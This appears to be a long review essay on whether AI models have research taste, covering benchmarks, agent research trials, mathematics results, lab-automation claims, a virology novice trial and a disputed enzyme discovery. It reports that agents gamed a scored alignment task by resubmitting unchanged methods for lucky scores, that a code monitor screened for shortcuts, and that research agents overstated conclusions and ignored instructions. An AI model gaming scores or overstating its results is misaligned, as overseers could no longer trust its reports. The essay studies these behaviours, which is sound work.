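Predictions of what a field has rewarded are easier to score than proposals for new research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests proposals, using a benchmark of social science research taste called SnyderBench. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study of American politics with an important causal question and a credible way to answer it. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

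AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without being told which was which. Hall and Myers chose students who did not know Snyder's work well. The graders answered two questions:

- Which design would more convincingly answer its own research question?
- Which proposal would teach us more about an important question in American politics, if the answers were not already known?

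This distinction resembles the one between experimental taste and problem choice. On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder. Older models tended to propose simple comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that had not. Such a comparison is unconvincing because the two groups probably already differed in other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or circumstance affects one group but not a similar one. A very close election is a standard example, since chance may decide which party wins.

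On the value of the question, the newest models mostly still lost.

The comparison on design is somewhat unfair to Snyder. Many of his papers are decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect in political science have risen since. More importantly, Snyder had to make his designs work with whatever he found, while someone writing a proposal can assume that the necessary records exist and that nothing else changed at the same time. Hall and Myers show that recent models can propose designs that look convincing to graders, but nobody has tried to carry out those designs.

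The comparison of questions is unfair to the models because the graders compared Snyder's successes with the models' typical proposals. Highly cited papers are the ones whose questions other researchers turned out to care about, and Snyder presumably had less successful ideas too. A fairer test would use his unpublished ideas, and Hall and Myers would like to run one if he agrees.

SnyderBench is mainly relevant to claim (c), that models good in one field tend to be good in others. The models' political science designs improved sharply at about the time that progress on TasteVal sped up, in December 2025. Claim (c) would explain this, but so would general improvement in AI. SnyderBench is only weak evidence for (a), because the models were trained on a great deal of social science and were given 22 examples. They may have learned to find natural experiments from political scientists and economists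 rather than from work in AI.

### Whether a good question is a stable target

Hall and Myers are unsure how to interpret the models' failure on questions. The models may lack a sense of what makes political research important. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so there may be nothing definite for a model to learn. Hall and Myers suggest that a research question may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a human made it.

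Graders can detect a real difference between two groups of questions even when they agree about individual pairs little more often than chance, so low agreement does not by itself show that the target is missing. If each grader prefers Snyder's question in 65% of comparisons, independently of the others, two graders will agree in 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. The difference they detect could be quality, which each grader perceives only weakly, or it could be style. Reviewers in IdeaTaste recognized most AI proposals as AI, and if SnyderBench's graders could do the same, they might have marked some AI questions down for that reason.

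Other evidence suggests that a field can have standards even when its members disagree. The management editors in Gong and colleagues' study agreed on the exact tier of a pitch barely more often than chance, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. A trained model also predicted the journal tier much better than a typical editor did. Hall and Myers's students may also have shared a standard that 20 or 30 votes on each question would have revealed.

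But even a stable standard might be only a convention. If political scientists consistently value questions about Congress more than questions about school boards, a model can learn this preference without learning which research would do more good. Neither SnyderBench nor journal tiers can distinguish these two kinds of learning. It would help to ask people outside the discipline who use its research, such as legislators' staff, which findings have changed their decisions.

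Hall and Myers find it hard to see how AI could outperform people at choosing questions if people do not agree. That seems right for any test that uses individual graders as the standard, since no model can consistently match graders who disagree with one another. A model could still outperform people on a measure that does not depend on a grader's first impression, such as whether the answers later prove useful.

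### Predicting results and judging arguments

Predictions of experimental results avoid this problem, because they can be checked against the actual results. In BrainBench, an early example from 2024, neuroscientists and language models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models did better than the neuroscientists. One of them, BrainGPT, was a small general model with extra training on the neuroscience literature. Gong and colleagues consider BrainGPT the closest precedent for their own work, because in both cases training on one field's record worked better than prompting a larger general model.

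A later working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, cited by Gong and colleagues, found that language models could predict the results of social science experiments about as well as human forecasters, with correlations near 0.85. These models had no research experience in neuroscience or social science, so models can evidently learn to predict results fairly well in several fields by reading. BrainGPT is evidence for (b), because the same kind of extra training could be tried in any field with enough published papers. The general models' success in both fields fits (c).

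BrainBench is an incomplete test of research taste, because choosing experiments well takes more than predicting their results. A researcher also has to know which predictions are uncertain and which results would matter. A model could score very highly on BrainBench and still recommend an experiment that would only confirm what everyone expects.

Most tests of AI, like these, have answers that a computer can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that the automatic scoring in its earlier tests of long tasks tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work. METR has begun to address the problem. According to Hall and Myers, its November 2026 capability update included "fuzzier" tasks, such as rating critiques of philosophical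 arguments.

Philosophy is a useful choice because it is far from programming and has no experiments to settle disputes. If models that are good at coding were also good at recognizing strong philosophical objections, that would be evidence for (c) and against Karpathy's impression that gains in measurable work do not carry over smoothly to softer work. The difficulty, as with SnyderBench, is that someone has to decide which critiques are good. Success would also be a poor guide to virology, because a philosopher can evaluate an argument from the page, while a virologist may need to know how a particular cell line behaves.

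### Differences between researchers

All these tests treat taste as something a whole field shares. If two good researchers in the same field want different things, there may be no single judgment to transfer. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn one researcher's taste at a time. They had five AI models each answer the same 400 real requests for research ideas, giving 2,000 ideas. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three AI models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored them.

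For each of these five raters, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how highly that rater would score an idea. They then tested every model on every rater's preferences, using requests not used in training. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as the two PhD researchers.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 |
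|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each PhD researcher's own reward model predicted their preferences best, but the other researcher's model was only 2 points worse in one case and 5 in the other. Most of what the reward models learned about these two people was therefore common to both. The AI raters' preferences were much less similar to the researchers'. Some of that gap may have come from the set-up, because only the reward models for the AI raters also received a literature review.

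The study shows that a person's preferences can be consistent enough to predict on new requests, though with only two people it cannot show how much taste usually varies. Disagreement between graders on SnyderBench could likewise reflect steady individual preferences, or it could mean that each grader was guessing. If Hall and Myers collected enough ratings from each student, they could use Gu and colleagues' method to find out which.

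Gu and colleagues also used each rater's reward model to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas that the rater would like. The PhD researchers preferred ideas from their own versions to ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older model than the best now available, in 19 of 30 comparisons in one set and 17 of 30 in the other. Neither result is strong, because someone with no preference would choose the tailored idea at least 19 times out of 30 about 10% of the time.

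Comparing a version trained for one rater with a version trained for another is the more relevant test of individual taste. Gu and colleagues ran this test only with AI raters. In every pairing, the version trained for the rater won more comparisons than the other version, which won between 3% and 37%. Nobody has yet shown that a human researcher prefers ideas tailored to them over ideas tailored to a colleague.

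TIGER is evidence for a version of (b) that applies to people, since one method learned five different sets of preferences. It needed each rater to rate 1,600 ideas, far more than most researchers would be willing to rate. TIGER does not yet test (a), but Gu and colleagues could use their data to do so, because the requests cover ten broad areas, including computing, the life sciences, economics and the humanities. They could train a reward model on a researcher's ratings of ideas in computing alone and see how well it predicts the same person's ratings in the life sciences. If it did much worse there, that would mean the researcher's taste differs between fields.

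## AI agents carrying out research in AI and mathematics

Most of the tests described so far measure one kind of judgment at a time. A researcher running a whole project also has to notice when an approach is failing, decide whether to repair or abandon it, and know when the evidence is good enough to stop. AI agents can now attempt all of this, but their success so far has depended heavily on whether somebody gave them a score to improve.

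### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings or have learned them in training. The original researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' work as if for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

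The first question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

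Both agents ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credits for experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web. Each could also pass work to subagents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts. The six days included 24 hours that Kirgis and colleagues added because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a "Weak Reject".

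The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The median prediction among twelve of the project's collaborators had been a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and most of them had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

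### Where the agents' judgment failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small set of hand-picked or artificial data, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent studying personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

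A small test can easily miss a real effect. If it detects one only 30% of the time, an agent that abandons a direction after one failed test will abandon 70% of the directions that would have worked. These agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they abandoned those first.

The agent studying tables then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The set-up may have encouraged such a paper, since the agent had to submit something and could not report that it had no answer.

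Better feedback would probably not have been enough. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The AI reviews listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

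Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better agents, because an AI company could reward agents for work the reviewer approved. This could teach taste without waiting for citations. But both papers were poor, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

Some of the failures had less to do with taste. Both agents exceeded the nine-page limit and forgot instructions about how long to explore. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

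### How much two cases can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approaches after spending months on the same questions. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or committed too early. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the reviewers' main objections were specific and the AI reviewers had raised many of them too.

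The software that ran the agents could also have held them back. A bug in it forced the agent studying tables to restart 14 times, losing some of its context each time, and the other agent to restart five times. To check whether the software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent clearly improved on the first by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on exploring hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

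In TasteVal, where the problem and the score were fixed, Opus 4.8 designed experiments almost as well as strong specialists. A lack of domain expertise is therefore unlikely to explain its failure on two open-ended questions in the same broad field. The failure suggests that AI lacks some of the judgment needed for a whole project, even in the field where it has had the most practice. However, newer models score two to three times higher on TasteVal and may also do better on whole projects. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

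### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on the same model a different kind of project, which was to reduce ten known alignment failures in small language models. Alignment failures are cases where an AI system doesn't behave as people intend. The ten included deception, invented facts, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

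Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a survey of the literature that other agents had prepared. Each agent repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, ranked several possible training methods and wrote a short paper describing its first choice.
2. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
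3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model scored 60% on a test of honesty and training raised this to 70%, the method closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed. A method that made no progress on any one test therefore scored zero overall.

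The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On sycophancy, however, two runs with the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents could learn from each result and try again, whereas the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and if the scores contain some luck, the highest will tend to overstate how good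 the method is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Their test of human guidance is more relevant to research taste. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that a human's choice of approach adds little when an agent can easily test many approaches itself. However, agents given a researcher's idea could abandon it after a fair try, and both groups had read the same literature.

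### What a measurable target changes

The two studies used the same model in the same broad field, so the contrast between them probably comes mostly from the tasks.

| | Shadow evaluations | Automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Raise scores on three to five tests |
| Evidence that an approach works | The agent's own experiments and AI reviews | A score after each short training run |
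| Attempts | One paper per question | About 150 scored methods per failure |
| Who decides what counts as success | The agent, and later the expert reviewers | Chen and colleagues, in advance |
| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten failures reduced |

The alignment agents also settled on a narrow range of ideas, but a score can make this bad habit harmless. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and their scores still kept rising. For two other failures, they switched to a different training method once it scored better. In the shadow evaluations, an agent that had settled on a poor approach received only criticism, and had to work out whether to add a caveat or start a new project.

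People had also already made many of the choices that required taste in the alignment project. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers knew how to measure, and for each one they chose several tests that measured it in different ways. When agents optimized only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a poor choice of target would have produced high scores but little real progress.

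Besides having a score, the alignment agents began every cycle in a fresh session and could see what the other agents had tried, which made it easier to abandon a failing method. One way to separate the effect of the score from the effect of these conditions would be to give the agents in a shadow evaluation the same cycle and shared record, but no score.

Agents can also exploit a measurable target. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating.

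AI companies have plenty of measurable work, such as making existing models run faster. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the shadow evaluation's authors accept that progress on such work may be rapid, but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole. They appeal to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much the whole process can. The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research, which they say nobody yet knows.

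### Open problems in mathematics

Agents have had their most striking successes in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On August 1, the company announced ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

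OpenAI released the August results with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Mathematicians spent days reading the nearly 250 pages that accompanied the ten results. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's original statement that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. The proofs may still be correct, but Astra had contributed fewer of the ideas than OpenAI had implied.

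A list of successes also gives no success rate. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted, it did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a fairer measure. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open, based on interest and difficulty. Five AI models then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

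If Astra also solved 3% of the problems OpenAI gave it, finding ten solutions would have taken about 330 attempts and, at $2,000 each, about $670,000. The true rate could be much higher, because OpenAI spent more on each problem and may have chosen easier ones. But a system that solves only 3% of a fixed list of problems can still produce ten solutions, and appear to have mastered the field, if it attempts enough problems.

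The list of unsolved problems has shrunk quickly since August. Epoch AI (2026) later counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including any that people solved without AI. The count shows that many of the problems were within reach, but it doesn't measure how well AI does alone, because outside the official test there is no limit on budgets, repeated attempts or human help. The models tested by the end of October could not have memorized these solutions, because their training data ended before anyone found them.

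In September, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. Checking for originality will take much longer than checking the Lean proofs. If the manuscripts are about as long on average as the ten August results, mathematicians have about 18,000 pages to read.

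### Transfer, or a second field with cheap checking

Success in both AI research and mathematics is weak evidence for claim (a), that the same judgment works in every field. Training data includes a great deal of mathematics, and an AI company can reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts, much as it can for code that passes its tests. The results fit claim (b), that one way of learning judgment works in every field, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers. A company could test (a) by training one model on exercises in both coding and mathematics and another on coding alone, then testing both on the Erdős problems. If the model trained on coding alone did nearly as well, much of its skill would have carried over from coding to mathematics.

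Even in mathematics, results are not always easy to check. OpenAI attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge in February and cautioned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean can check proofs automatically, but only after a person or an AI has translated both the problem and the proof into its formal language.

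The evidence of transfer is better within mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. But the model, like the physicist who won on InnoCentive, transferred a method, which does not require general research taste.

The results also provide little evidence about AI's ability to choose problems, because Erdős, Bloom and OpenAI's staff had already chosen them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the barrier to a result is often as simple as asking the right question. He quotes a report that two models already available, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the same results in ordinary chat sessions. However, they had an advantage over Astra because their users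 already knew that an AI could solve the problem.

Choosing a problem well becomes more valuable if solving it becomes easy. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. A computer also cannot settle which directions are promising. *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the open problems in another of its test sets by significance.

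### How the laboratories measure their own automation

AI companies can observe far more research by agents than outsiders can. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

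At AL5, the top level, an AI would identify the problem and decide what work it requires, but at AL4 a person still writes the prompt. Claude could therefore lead every task in the company at AL4 without choosing a research direction, so the 26% is mostly evidence about execution and experimental taste. The figure does not show how important the tasks were, or whether researchers now give Claude more of the work that suits it.

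OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

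eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's figures show how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs twenty experiments nobody needed would raise the amount of agent work without advancing the research.

Both companies report on themselves and have reasons to want their models to look capable. Anthropic drew its figure from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

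METR later estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This is the best outside check so far on the company's account, but Globaïa (2026) describes the estimate as covering well-specified tasks, the kind agents already do best. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could run shadow evaluations on the company's unpublished projects and repeat them with each new model to see whether judgment on open-ended questions is improving as fast as the scores.

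## Laboratory skill and field knowledge outside computing

An AI agent can test ideas in mathematics or machine learning on a computer, but testing an idea in biology usually requires living material, trained hands, working equipment and time. If AI makes little difference in biology, the cause could be poor judgment about which experiments to run, a lack of the tacit skill needed to run them, or a shortage of time at the laboratory bench. Better training could improve an AI's judgment and robots could replace unskilled hands, but relieving a shortage of bench time requires more laboratory benches.

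### A randomized trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together imitate a virology procedure. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

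On the study's main measure, 4 of 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

So few novices finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time, and would miss a tripling about one time in four.

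The trial does rule out the result many people expected. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 27.0%. Those rates would have meant about 31 and 21 finishers instead of four. The internet group also did worse than predicted, so some of the shortfall is due to the tasks being harder than expected. But mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to do this work.

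To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Other results also favored the AI group. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

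The trial suggests that AI helped a little, and probably did not make success on a typical task more than 2.6 times as likely. That upper limit applies only to models of that time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 came out when the trial was more than half over, and on TasteVal the compute multiplier of Opus 5.5 is about 19 times that of GPT-5. TasteVal measures AI research rather than laboratory work, but models are changing so fast that the 1.4 figure is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help a beginner.

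### What held the novices back

Hong and colleagues set the goals, so their trial provides no evidence about the choice of research problems. It helps separate tacit skill from other obstacles, and the results do not fit the simple explanation that the AI had the knowledge and the beginners lacked the manual skill.

More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor, although this task was expected to depend most on tacit skill. Trainees normally learn from a mentor how to keep their work sterile and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Some of what Collins calls somatic knowledge can evidently be learned from video, even if it is hard to learn from written instructions.

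The models' worst failures came from gaps in explicit knowledge or errors in reasoning, not from a lack of manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. A better model could avoid these errors without any laboratory experience.

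A third obstacle was that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. An experienced biologist might have noticed a wrong sequence or asked a better question. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that extra advice did little for people who could not evaluate it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

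A second trial could separate these causes by recruiting experienced technicians who had never done these tasks. If AI helped them much more than it helped the novices, the models' knowledge was good enough and the novices couldn't use it. If AI helped them equally little, the advice was probably the problem.

### Why written and bench skill diverge

The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, consists of 279 practical questions about laboratory work, such as what might have gone wrong in an experiment. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. By the time of the trial, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of this general kind, and Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models partly for their scores on this one. So models that did very well on written tests made little measurable difference when beginners used their advice in the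 laboratory.

Models have since kept a wide lead over human experts on written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a model called Beam gave exactly the right answer 61% of the time on a related test about human pathogens, compared with 31% for human experts. The report treats such tests as measures of practical knowledge, not of the ability to complete a project.

The experts answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, but people with that score can still run a successful laboratory, because there they can ask a colleague, look something up or repeat a failed experiment. They also work mostly on problems they have met before. A written test removes these advantages, so a model could beat experts by 30 points on the test and still be much less useful in practice.

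Whoever wrote a test question has also done part of the work of solving it, by noticing that something is wrong, deciding which facts matter and leaving out the rest. A beginner looking at a dish of cells may not realize there is a problem to ask about. Images can help with this, and 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test require them, but Beam attempted only the other 107. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image, so they couldn't benefit from its ability to recognize unhealthy cells in a picture.

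Written tests are still relevant to research taste, since explaining a failed experiment is part of learning from it. The scores suggest that models can learn some of virology's experimental taste from text, without bench experience. This fits claim (b), that one way of learning judgment works in every field. It isn't evidence for claim (a), that the same judgment works everywhere, because the models were trained on a great deal of virology text. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to choose the next one well.

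Some gaps in models' knowledge of virology have been easy to fill. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes a test in which several AI agents had to retrieve records from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use every day. Even the strongest agents were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When Luebbert's team gave them a tool written for that database, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Virologists presumably know how to get the right records from the database, but nobody had put that knowledge in a form the agents could use reliably. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and once one team has written it into software, any agent can use it.

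### Anthropic's enzyme system

The trial tested whether AI could help people do known procedures. Anthropic claimed something closer to research taste in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), which reports that Claude found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

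In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought agents could help search DNA databases. These databases are far too large for people to read, so biologists use programs that look for features chosen in advance. The programs miss oddities that nobody thought to look for. A human expert would notice them, but cannot examine billions of sequences.

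The team therefore asked agents to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed that one of the 20 was beside a row of repeated sequences and a second, unfamiliar gene. The agent counted the repeats, measured their spacing, searched the literature and filed a report for the scientists.

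Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that biologists had already published the virus's genome in 2021 and identified the enzyme in it, but had not described the repeats or the second gene.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of enzyme to search for | Anthropic's scientists |
| Reducing more than 200,000 genes to 20 | The agents |
| Noticing the repeats and judging them worth reporting | One agent |
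| Laboratory experiments on the system | Anthropic's scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody yet |

Nanda counts noticing that an odd result deserves a closer look as part of research taste, and here an agent seems to have done this in biology. But biologists have known since CRISPR that repeated DNA next to an unusual gene can be important, and the agent could have learned this by reading. Recognizing a promising sign that the field already values is useful, but it takes less originality than seeing promise in something biologists had been ignoring.

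A follow-up experiment by the same team shows that this kind of noticing depends on how a model examines its data. Seven models had to describe the system from the same sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and came with a set of analysis tools, one model's success rate fell to 32%. In 39% of its attempts with files, that model never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. Choosing how to inspect data is part of experimental taste, so the weakness was in the model's judgment rather than its ability to recognize the pattern. A person could largely correct it with a simple instruction to read the raw sequence first.

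### The Copenhagen group's account

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them since, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

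Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says information about his research may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot read them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

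The published evidence addresses parts of the dispute but does not settle it. Several models could spot the repeats when given the DNA, so the agent did not need to have seen Mestre's drafts to find them. Yoon and colleagues also traced the behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. However, spotting the repeats was probably easier than picking this gene out of more than 200,000, which the agents had to do first. A hint in the training data or instructions could have made the gene look more interesting than the rest.

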